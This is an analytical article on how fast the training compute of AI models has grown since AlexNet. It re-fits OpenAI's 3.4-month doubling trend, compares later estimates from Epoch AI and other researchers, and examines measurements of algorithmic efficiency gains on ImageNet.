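| AlexNet, if it had used 10 times as much | September 2012 | 34,400-fold | 4.0 |
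| DistBelief NNLM | January 2013 | 61,800-fold | 3.6 |

The size of the rise is a poor guide to the growth rate. Starting from the 2011 digit reader instead of AlexNet makes the rise nine times larger, but the doubling time is almost the same because the extra growth took an extra year. Readers can't work out a growth rate from the 300,000-fold figure without its dates.

Starting from SB-LM gives the same 115,000-fold rise as starting from a hypothetical AlexNet with three times its real training compute, but a very different doubling time, entirely because the start dates differ. No run in Epoch AI's data exceeded SB-LM from June 2007 to September 2012, so a growth rate measured from 2007 averages five years without a new record and five years of very fast growth. A measure of how fast the record grew after September 2012 should use SB-LM's compute as the starting value at that date, because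 it was still the record. This gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The baseline affects the doubling time more if the total rise in compute is smaller. If only AlphaGo Zero's learning compute counts, tripling AlexNet's training compute would raise the doubling time from 5.8 months to 6.8, and multiplying it by ten would raise the doubling time to 8.5.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's trend line

Testing OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time requires compute values for all 15 systems used for the trend line. OpenAI and Carey provide 12 of them, and Epoch AI's table has values for GoogLeNet (1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.017 pfs-days) and the Dota 2 program (6.0 × 10^20 FLOP, or 6.9 pfs-days).

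AlphaZero's compute estimate is the least reliable input, because Epoch AI's current value seems to leave out self-play. The calculation below assumes 430 petaflop/s-days, including self-play. This assumption has little effect on the result, since any value from 100 to 1,860 petaflop/s-days would give a doubling time between 3.3 and 3.5 months for the whole set.

The fit uses the standard least-squares formula, where t is a system's publication date in years, y is the base-10 logarithm of its compute, and a bar marks the average over all systems:

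slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

The slope is the yearly growth in compute, measured in powers of ten. Dividing 3.61 (12 × log₁₀ 2) by the slope gives the doubling time in months. For the 15 systems the slope is 1.074, so compute grew about 12-fold a year and doubled every 3.4 months. This agrees with OpenAI's published result, which suggests that the inputs are close to those OpenAI used.

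The earliest system in the fit is the June 2012 dropout network, not AlexNet, according to Epoch AI's dates. Dating AlexNet to June 1, as OpenAI's efficiency table does, lengthens the fitted doubling time to 3.5 months.

The next table changes one thing at a time. All of these refits are new calculations, not results that OpenAI published.

| What changes | Refit | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
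|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 15 systems | 3.4 | 12-fold |
| AlexNet's value | 3 times lower | 3.3 | 13-fold |
| AlexNet's value | 3 times higher | 3.5 | 11-fold |
| AlexNet's value | 10 times higher | 3.6 | 10-fold |
| Start date | Add the two 2007 language models | 8.3 | 2.7-fold |
| Start date | Add Epoch AI's ten models from 2010 and 2011 | 4.0 | 8-fold |
| Start date | Drop AlexNet and the dropout network | 2.6 | 23-fold |
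| Systems | Drop AlexNet | 3.1 | 15-fold |
| Systems | Drop DQN | 3.7 | 9-fold |
| Systems | Add Google's runs of July 2012 and January 2013 | 3.8 | 9-fold |
| Systems | Add the original transformer | 3.7 | 9-fold |
| Later values | Epoch AI's current AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 4.4 | 7-fold |
| All values | Epoch AI's current figures wherever it has them | 4.6 | 6-fold |

The fit is also imprecise because it uses only 15 points. The usual 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 2.6 to 4.9 months. Most of the refits above fall inside it, including the one without AlexNet. The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval is valid only if the systems are a random sample around a straight trend, and they are not.

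### Why including AlexNet slows the fitted growth

Including AlexNet lowers the measured growth rate in OpenAI's fit. AlexNet used 0.0054 pfs-days, about 13 times the 0.0004 pfs-days that the fitted line gives for its date. Because AlexNet is above the line at its early end, it pulls that end up and makes the line flatter. Without AlexNet, the line is steeper and the doubling time falls from 3.4 to 3.1 months.

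Changing one system's y by some amount changes the slope by that amount times (t − t̄), divided by the sum in the formula's denominator. AlexNet is 2.76 years earlier than the 15 systems' average date of early July 2015, and the denominator is 45.0. A tenfold increase in AlexNet's compute adds 1 to its y and so changes the slope by −2.76 ÷ 45.0, or about −0.06, lowering it from 1.07 to 1.01.

AlexNet is far above the fitted line partly because DQN, the Atari program, pulls the early part of the line down. DQN used about 300 times less compute than the line implies for its date. Without DQN, AlexNet is less than five times above the line. The two systems distort the result in opposite directions by similar amounts, so dropping both gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, close to the original result.

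AlexNet also lies above the line because a straight line fits these systems poorly. Growth was slower before 2016 than afterward, so systems from both ends of the period tend to be above the line, while Deep Speech 2 and ResNet, both from December 2015, are below it by factors of roughly four and nine.

AlphaGo Zero is about 17 times above the line, nearly the same as AlexNet. The two excesses nearly cancel, so the two-endpoint calculation gives almost the same doubling time as the fit. If OpenAI had instead compared AlphaGo Zero with a system exactly on the line in September 2012, it would have exaggerated growth, because only the later system would have used unusually much compute for its date. The rise would have been 4.6 million-fold and the doubling time 2.7 months.

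### Errors in AlexNet's value

The uncertainty about AlexNet's training compute is too small to matter here. The operation count is probably accurate to within about 10%, and an error of that size would change even the two-endpoint doubling time by less than 0.03 months. A tenfold error would add 0.7 months to the two-endpoint doubling time but only 0.2 months to the fitted one, because the fit also depends on the other 14 systems.

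AlexNet's compute estimate matters even less in larger datasets. Sevilla and colleagues include more than 90 models from AlexNet's time onward, and a tenfold error in one early estimate would change their doubling time by roughly 0.1 months.

### The start date

Moving the start of OpenAI's trend has a much larger effect. Extending it back to 2010, by adding the ten models from 2010 and 2011 in Epoch AI's table, gives a doubling time of 4.0 months. Starting it after 2012, by dropping AlexNet and the dropout network, gives 2.6 months. The start year matters this much because OpenAI's trend covers only five years and growth sped up during them. Extending the steep line from 2012 to 2017 backward gives values about ten times too low for the models of 2010 and 2011.

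Including DQN exaggerates the effect of starting late. It is one of the two earliest systems left after the 2012 systems are excluded, and its very low training compute makes the trend line steeper. Without DQN, the doubling time after 2012 is 3.0 months.

Sevilla and colleagues tested the same choice using data from a longer period and found almost no difference. The table shows their results for all models through early 2022, with 95% confidence intervals.

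| Start of the period | Number of models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0 to 6.2 |
| 2012 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.7 |

Starting the period exactly at AlexNet's date gives the same doubling time of 5.7 months. Without the models classified as exceptionally large, the doubling times are again 5.6 and 5.7 months. Over a decade, the difference between these two rates amounts to only about 30% in total compute.

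The two tests disagree because they cover periods of different lengths. Sevilla and colleagues' data extend more than four years past the end of OpenAI's, and only seven of their 98 models come from 2010 and 2011. Those seven lie close to the gentler long-run trend, so removing them hardly changes the slope. The same years stand out from the trend in OpenAI's shorter, steeper series.

The choice between 2010 and 2012 therefore makes no practical difference to long-run estimates, but their test does not support OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time or cover starting dates before 2010. Adding the 2007 language models to OpenAI's 15 systems raises the doubling time to 8.3 months, mostly because this counts two very different models from before the fast growth began.

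### The choice of systems

OpenAI's preference for systems that used a lot of compute for their time doesn't necessarily bias the measured growth rate. If OpenAI always picked systems that used ten times the average compute, the trend line would be higher but its slope would be the same. Less-cited papers tend to report smaller experiments, and Sevilla and colleagues similarly argue that adding them evenly across the years would lower the trend line without changing the doubling time. The preference biases the growth rate only if OpenAI applied it more strictly in some years than in others.

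The choice of which results to chart seems to have biased the measured growth rate. The chart includes DQN but leaves out the 2017 transformer, which used about 3,300 times as much compute as DQN. Adding just the transformer lengthens the doubling time to 3.7 months. Adding all six of the modest-compute results in OpenAI's appendix gives 3.3 months, because most of them date from 2013 and 2014 and lower the early part of the line. Four of the six are upper limits, and lower values for them would shorten the doubling time further. OpenAI wrote that these results were not material to its analysis. That is true of the six as a group, but adding the transformer alone has as much effect as dropping DQN.

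However, OpenAI omitted some early runs that used more compute than AlexNet, including Google's image learner and its language model of January 2013. Adding these two slows the fitted growth to a doubling time of 3.8 months. OpenAI required enough published detail to estimate a model's compute, and these two may not have met that condition.

Sevilla and colleagues use a more explicit rule for very small systems. They exclude any model whose log compute is more than two standard deviations below the average for models published within 1.5 years of it. The rule removed five of their 123 models, many of them from fairly new fields such as poker. A similar cutoff measured from OpenAI's fitted line would remove DQN, which is 2.4 standard deviations below the line.

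"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" also analyses the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, using its own selection of 31 models, about twice as many as OpenAI had. Compute doubled every 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. Excluding seven exceptionally large models raised the doubling time to 4.5 months. The fitted line for all 31 models starts at about 10^16 FLOP, and AlexNet's compute is nearly 50 times higher. The larger sample supports OpenAI's finding that growth was very fast in these years, but the interval is wide enough that the true rate could be well below the one OpenAI reported.

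The effect of selection is easier to see over a longer period. In Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, compute for all notable models grew 3.2-fold a year between 2010 and June 2020, doubling every 7.2 months. Over the same years, compute for models that ranked among the ten largest at release grew 6.9-fold a year, doubling every 4.3 months. Both rates start from the same year, so the difference comes entirely from which models are included.

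Within the frontier group, the cutoff matters much less. When Epoch AI varied it between the top 5 and the top 20, estimated growth from 2010 to May 2024 stayed between 5.2-fold and 5.4-fold a year. On the values above, AlexNet is in the top 5, since only three earlier runs were larger. It is a reasonable baseline for a trend in the largest neural network runs, provided the later systems are also among the largest of their time. AlexNet's compute was unusually high for a notable model, so comparing it with an ordinary later model would understate growth in typical notable models.

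## What growth have later datasets found since AlexNet?

Datasets that run past 2018 show training compute growing four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s, or doubling every five to six months. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time fits only the years up to 2017. The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, and used about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from AlexNet onwards, training runs would have reached that size in spring 2021.

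### Did growth stop after AlphaGo Zero?

Almost three years after OpenAI published its chart, Lyzhov (2021) added newer systems to it in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. The compute used in the largest run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Lyzhov calculated that staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a training run about 100 times as large as that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million, and Lyzhov estimated that the larger run would have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion.

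According to Sevilla and colleagues, Lyzhov's figures imply that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's 1,860 pfs-days for AlphaGo Zero and Epoch AI's current 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 give a ratio of 1.9. With either ratio, the training compute record would have needed more than two years to double.

Some of Lyzhov's inputs were uncertain. For AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, Lyzhov estimated 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 12 agents training for 44 days. An earlier calculation had assumed 600 agents and gave 2.4 × 10^24, which would have roughly matched the trend. A commenter objected that Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that carry them, and put the figure at 6 × 10^22. Epoch AI now lists 1.1 × 10^23, which is also too low to match the trend.

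Whether AlphaGo Zero's self-play is counted matters more. Without it, Google's 2016 translation system still held the record in October 2017, and GPT-3 used 47 times as much compute as that system. The record then doubled every 5.6 months from October 2017 to May 2020, or every 7.9 months if the period starts with the translation system's release. From AlexNet to those two starting dates, it had doubled every 4.4 and 3.5 months, respectively. Growth slowed after 2017 under either count, but it nearly stopped only if the self-play is included.

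### Could the 2018 rate have lasted?

Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that it could not. Their report, *AI and Compute*, has the same title as OpenAI's analysis and also measures growth from 2012. It states that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that popularized deep learning. The two models are presumably GPT-3 and AlexNet, and the current values for their compute give a ratio of 660,000.

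Lohn and Musser extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend and compared the cost of a single cutting-edge model with US GDP, which they assumed would grow 3% a year from its 2019 level. If the price of compute stayed the same, one model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If the price halved every four years, that would happen five months later, in November 2026. The delay is short because, on OpenAI's trend, compute doubles about 14 times in the four years it takes the price to halve.

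Both dates have passed, and training runs cost far less than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million.

Lohn and Musser also pointed to the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of engineering very large training runs. CSET's summary of their report calls it "almost certain" that developers could not manage all of these constraints well enough to maintain the previous decade's growth. They expected researchers to turn partly to more efficient algorithms and more specialised applications. They were right that the 3.4-month doubling would not last, but compute continued to grow quickly, and Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

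### Did one trend slow down, or did OpenAI mix two?

Sevilla and colleagues' data give a doubling time of 3.7 months for the years on OpenAI's chart, nearly the same as OpenAI's estimate, and 5.7 months for 2012 to early 2022. Most of the difference between the two estimates therefore comes from the years after 2017.

Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that a single trend slowed after 2017. The other is that a separate group of exceptionally large models appeared in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, and that OpenAI fitted one line through both groups. The table shows their results before and after AlphaZero's release in December 2017.

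| Models | Period | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| All | December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| Without the exceptionally large | September 2012 to December 2017 | 24 | 4.5 | 3.2 to 7.8 |
| Without the exceptionally large | December 2017 to February 2022 | 47 | 4.2 | 3.1 to 6.0 |
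| Exceptionally large only | September 2015 to December 2017 | 7 | 3.0 | 2.1 to 3.5 |
| Exceptionally large only | December 2017 to February 2022 | 15 | 8.7 | 5.4 to 14.6 |

The evidence for a single slowing trend is weak. The doubling time for all models rose only from 3.7 months in the earlier period to 4.5 months in the later one, and the intervals overlap widely. Both values are shorter than the 5.7 months for the whole decade, which a change in growth rate alone cannot explain. The fitted line for the earlier period ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the later one starts at about 5 × 10^19, a twentieth as much. The later data must include a larger share of ordinary-sized systems, so the mix of models changed as well as the growth rate.

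The two-group explanation can account for OpenAI's result without any group of models growing that fast for five years. Suppose that ordinary models doubled in compute every 5.7 months, and that large companies then began training models 100 times larger. In the 60.6 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, ordinary growth would supply 10.6 doublings and the hundredfold jump another 6.6:

60.6 months ÷ (10.6 + 6.6) = 3.5 months

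It also helps explain Lyzhov's result. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 both came after the jump, so comparing them measures only growth among the largest models. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of these models doubled every 9.9 months between 2015 and 2022.

They favour the two-group explanation, partly because growth among the other models hardly changed after 2017. But they say they are not confident in the distinction. They chose the exceptionally large models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. Their early large models include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, whose compute estimates Epoch AI has since sharply lowered. A sizeable gap still remains, since Google's 2016 translation system used more than 60 times as much compute as the trend line for ordinary models had reached by the end of 2017.

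### Epoch AI's 2024 analysis

By 2024, Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates as in 2022. It found that training compute for notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010 (90% confidence interval 3.7 to 4.6), doubling every 5.9 months. Frontier models had grown 5.3-fold a year (4.9 to 5.7), doubling every 5.0 months.

Growth in training compute for frontier models slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year in Epoch AI's preferred fit, which excludes two AlphaGo systems. For notable models as a whole, no alternative fitted clearly better than steady exponential growth. Compute for the largest models had been growing faster than for the rest, but after 2018 it grew at about the same rate. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also describes steep growth for the largest models during most of the 2010s and slower growth since.

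Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available. AlexNet, for example, was trained on two gaming cards. Once researchers saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly by using more of the existing hardware. Runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

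In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI applies similar reasoning to future compute growth. A company spending less than $30 million can rent GPUs almost immediately, while buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three.

Longer training runs have also contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects this source of growth to run out. The training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. There are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, which is about 50 times as long as AlexNet's run. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027.

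Catching up with other fields can look like a faster trend in training compute, as it did for language models. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but these models had started far below the largest models in other fields. The largest language models caught up around mid-2020, and their growth then slowed to about 5-fold a year (3.1 to 7.3).

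### Do these rates predict later models?

Epoch AI tested its growth rates by projecting from GPT-3 how much training compute the largest models should have used in 2023. Growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 5 times a year gives 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. For December 2023, the two rates give 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, and Google's Gemini Ultra used an estimated 5 × 10^25. Doubling every 3.4 months from GPT-3 would have given about 3 × 10^26 for March 2023, or 14 times the estimate for GPT-4.

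The test is partly circular, because Epoch AI calculated the rates from data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Its rates for the years up to June 2020, 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for frontier models, give between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023. The true value falls inside this range, but a forecaster in 2020 could have been wrong by a factor of about three in either direction.

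### Which growth rate is current?

Several of Epoch AI's rates are in circulation. They differ in the models they cover, the period, and when Epoch AI calculated them.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable, 2024 analysis | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 |
| Notable, current headline | Since 2010 | 4.4-fold | 5.6 |
| Notable, current regression table | Since 2010 | 4.7-fold | 5.4 |
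| Frontier, 2024 analysis | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 |
| Frontier, later part only | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 |
| Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. It covers growth since 2020, so AlexNet has no effect on it.

On the same page, Epoch AI reports annual growth of 4.4-fold in the headline and 4.7-fold from a regression, without explaining the difference. Most likely it refitted the trend after adding models and did not update the headline. The regression covers 428 models, and its 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2 includes the headline figure. The difference is small for one year but compounds to a factor of 2.3 over the nearly 13 years from AlexNet to Grok 4.

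The definition of a notable model has changed too. In 2024, a model could qualify if its paper had more than 1,000 citations. Epoch AI has since raised that threshold to 5,000. A model can also qualify if it cost more than $1 million to train and at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far.

The cost criterion could make measured growth look faster. Recent models can be included because they were expensive, which usually means they used a lot of compute, while AlexNet and other cheap early models had to qualify through citations, performance or historical importance. This may explain part of the rise from 4.1-fold to 4.7-fold, though newly added models could also have changed the result.

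*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a separate trend to Epoch AI's data on 47 frontier models released between September 2010 and August 2024. It finds a doubling time of 5.3 months (95% interval 5.1 to 5.5), or growth of 4.8-fold a year. The 5.3-month doubling time is easy to confuse with Epoch AI's 5.3-fold yearly growth, which means a doubling every 5.0 months. The two results are close but not independent, because both use Epoch AI's compute estimates.

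### From AlexNet to the largest known run

In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 1.06 billion times AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17, or almost exactly 30 doublings. The two systems came out 153.3 months apart:

153.3 months ÷ log₂(1.06 billion) = 5.1 months

The next table shows the same calculation for earlier record-setting models. The last column compares each model with what would be expected if training compute had doubled every 3.4 months starting from AlexNet.

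| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to AlexNet | Doubling time since AlexNet (months) | Predicted compute ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with self-play | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 344,000 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 660,000 | 4.8 | 200 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 45 million | 4.9 | 2,900 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 106 million | 5.0 | 7,200 |
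| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 745 million | 5.0 | 19,000 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.06 billion | 5.1 | 35,000 |

If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run would have reached about 1.8 × 10^31 FLOP by July 2025. That is about 35,000 times as large as a current frontier run, which costs roughly $500 million. At the same price per FLOP, the larger run would cost about $17.5 trillion.

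The factor of 35,000 depends heavily on how the doubling time is rounded, because small differences compound over 45 doublings. With a doubling time of 3.43 months, the value in the caption of OpenAI's original chart, the factor falls to about 27,000. Both figures also come from a trend drawn through AlexNet, which lies well above OpenAI's fitted line. Extending the fitted line instead gives a training run about 2,700 times as large as Grok 4's.

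The average doubling time of 5.1 months since AlexNet includes the fast growth before 2018. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record for training compute grew 4.2-fold a year and doubled every 5.8 months, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models after 2018. A recent rate is therefore a better basis for projecting forward from Grok 4 than the average since AlexNet.

Errors in Grok 4's value have little effect on that average. If the true figure were three times higher or lower, the doubling time since AlexNet would be 4.9 or 5.4 months. Even a 30-fold error would leave it between 4.4 and 6.1 months.

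It is less certain that Grok 4 was the largest run, because developers of leading models often do not publish the numbers needed for an estimate. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but labels the value speculative, since it rests mainly on comparisons with other models. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 may have used 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. The top of that range would roughly equal Grok 4's compute.

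At fivefold growth a year, the record should have risen more than sixfold in the 14 months after Grok 4, to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. No public estimate is that high, which could mean that growth slowed or that developers kept larger runs secret. Some evidence suggests a deliberate pause in the largest runs. The news outlet Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that AI companies were using a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods. It added that Grok 4, despite training on more data than any earlier model, had not proved markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

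### AlexNet in current public reports

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare, still starts its chart of leading models' training compute in 2012, using Epoch AI's data through 2025. The report says that compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5-fold a year in "recent years", but doesn't present this as the average since 2012. It says training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, and elsewhere that it would reach roughly 3,000 times today's level if the trend continued. These figures correspond to three and five years of fivefold growth, respectively.

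The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has used AlexNet less consistently. A compute chart in Stanford HAI (2025), a set of policy highlights from that year's edition, covers 2012 to 2024 and labels AlexNet. The chart measures compute in petaFLOP (10^15 operations), so AlexNet's value is about 470. The main compute chart in the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) starts in 2003, and another comparing American and Chinese models starts in 2018.

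The 2026 edition also reports that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This figure refers to the world's total stock of AI chips, though readers could mistake it for growth in training compute.

The 2026 edition's chart of carbon emissions from training still starts with AlexNet. Stanford HAI estimates 0.01 tons of CO₂ equivalent for AlexNet and 72,816 tons for Grok 4, a rise of about 7 million-fold. Compute rose about a billionfold over the same period, so emissions per operation fell by a factor of roughly 150. The factor could be anywhere from about 70 to 220 because AlexNet's emissions are rounded to a single digit.

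## How is AlexNet used to measure gains in training efficiency?

Researchers can also use AlexNet to measure gains in training efficiency by holding its accuracy fixed and measuring how little compute a newer network needs to match it. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain in that time.

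### Measuring the 44-fold gain

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, roughly the final score of their re-implemented AlexNet. They trained 14 networks, mostly with example code from the software library PyTorch, and got the figures for a fifteenth, EfficientNet, from its designers. They calculated each network's compute by multiplying the number of passes through the data it needed to reach that accuracy by the number of images and the amount of arithmetic per image.

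"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" reports little tuning, but changing the learning rate schedule made a difference. The suggested settings cut the rate tenfold at fixed intervals, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on their 31st pass through the training data, right after the first cut. Lowering the rate smoothly got them there sooner and often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet kept the stepped schedule from its original paper.

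The table shows the networks that set a new efficiency record. Its compute column counts each multiply-add as two FLOP, so the values are twice those Hernandez and Brown used.

| Network | Date | Passes through the data | Multiply-adds per image (millions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 770 | 5.3 × 10^17 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 4.3 |
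| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 570 | 4.8 × 10^16 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 140 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 140 | 2.2 × 10^16 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 390 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 44 |

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these six gains, using the dates in OpenAI's online efficiency table, gives a halving time of 15.7 months, which rounds to the published 16. Using only the first and last gains gives 15.4 months.

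The networks saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet does 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but trains in an eleventh of the passes. ShuffleNet saves more on the arithmetic per image. Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas, including sparser connections, shortcuts around layers, automated design searches and batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training. They ran only a few experiments to separate the effects of these ideas, so how much each one contributed is partly a matter of judgment.

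### Why training runs grew anyway

The compute needed to reach an old result can fall while the compute used to reach new ones rises. In 2019, training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, less than the larger image networks of 2011 had used. The researchers behind the largest runs used far more because they wanted results that AlexNet's successors could not achieve with that amount of compute.

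OpenAI compares gains in training efficiency to inflation in reverse, because a given amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. Raw compute totals from different years are therefore not directly comparable. Better efficiency can also encourage larger training runs, because each operation achieves more.

### How much depends on AlexNet?

Any compute wasted in training AlexNet inflates the measured gains of later networks. If a better-run training of AlexNet could have reached the target accuracy with half the compute, each of those gains would be half as large.

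The re-implemented AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the other 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown note that they would have reported a 30-fold gain if the original training run had stopped at 62 passes. AlexNet might also have benefited from the smoother learning-rate schedule that helped the other networks. The next table shows how much these two changes would affect the measured gain, using only the endpoints.

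| AlexNet's compute | Gain by 2019 | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 44 | 15.4 |
| 62 passes instead of 90 | 30 | 17.1 |
| Half as much | 22 | 18.8 |
| A quarter as much | 11 | 24.3 |

The last two rows assume that AlexNet would have gained as much from a smoother schedule as the networks with the largest gains often did. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, because the target was AlexNet's own final accuracy, which the other networks passed early in training.

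Other biases understate the efficiency gain. AlexNet was the only network optimized for this level of accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, a 2015 network built for higher accuracy, to a more suitable size, it reached the target with 2.1 times less compute. Counting whole passes also hides part of EfficientNet's gain. The network reached the target during its fourth pass, so its true advantage could be from 44-fold to 59-fold.

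### What a single accuracy target can miss

VGG-11, a 2014 network, needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach the target accuracy, so it was less efficient by this measure. It went on to reach 86.8% accuracy, which AlexNet could not, but the compute needed to reach a fixed target does not reflect improvements beyond that target.

The 44-fold figure also excludes the advance made by AlexNet itself. Older methods would have needed far more compute to match AlexNet, if they could have matched it at all. Hernandez and Brown think new capabilities account for more of the progress in AI than the efficiency gains that follow, so they consider the figure an underestimate of algorithmic progress.

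They also tried a harder target, ResNet-50's 92.9% accuracy, and reported a tenfold gain in four years and a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was close to 16 months, but the figures don't match well. A tenfold gain in four years means a halving every 14 months, and the compute values in OpenAI's online table imply a 23-fold gain. They called the ResNet-50 check "shallow", and it is weak evidence that the choice of target makes no difference.

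Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, avoided choosing a target. They fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than 100 image networks, relating accuracy to compute, the amount of data and the year. AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP is their unit of compute, so an error in that value would barely affect the result. The halving time comes from two fitted coefficients:

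halving time in years = ln 2 × (effect of compute on accuracy) ÷ (effect of one year on accuracy)

The estimate is nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is well inside that range, so the two results do not conflict.

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their halving time is 9 months rather than 16, and neither is fully convincing. One is that an easy target understates progress, because older methods can reach it with modest amounts of extra compute. Their own calculations show a strong effect for very hard targets, with a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% top-1 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is the first guess), 6.7 months for 80% and 0.7 months for 88%. But they put AlexNet at about 63%, where their model still gives a halving time of under eight months, so the low target explains little of the gap.

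Re-implementing an old network with faster software libraries makes it look better than it was if training is measured by time, because each operation takes less time. Both studies count operations instead, so faster libraries don't affect their results.

A more serious problem for estimates from published results in general is that developers with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, as Whitfill points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Comparing their models with other developers' can then give a wrong estimate of how much scale helps. This distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress, which is whatever improvement scale does not explain. For language models, Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the bias overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula has the same structure, so their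 result could have a similar bias, though not necessarily in the same direction or to the same degree. Retraining networks under similar conditions, as Hernandez and Brown did, largely avoids the problem.

### Can the two trends be multiplied?

Hernandez and Brown multiplied OpenAI's estimate of a 300,000-fold rise in training compute by the 25-fold efficiency gain achieved by 2018. They concluded that the "effective compute" of the largest experiments had risen 7.5 million-fold since 2012. Effective compute here means the compute needed to match the new results by simply scaling up 2012 methods. They described this calculation as more speculative than the rest of their paper. The increase falls to about 34,000-fold if only AlphaGo Zero's learning is counted.

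Multiplication also requires an assumption about scale:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain at that amount of compute

The 25-fold efficiency gain comes from training ShuffleNet to classify photographs, which took about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used more than seven million times as much compute to learn a different task, playing Go. If the efficiency gain doubled with every tenfold increase in compute, it would grow from 25-fold at ShuffleNet's scale to roughly 3,000-fold at AlphaGo Zero's. If it halved with every tenfold increase, the newer methods would become less efficient than the old ones well before AlphaGo Zero's scale.

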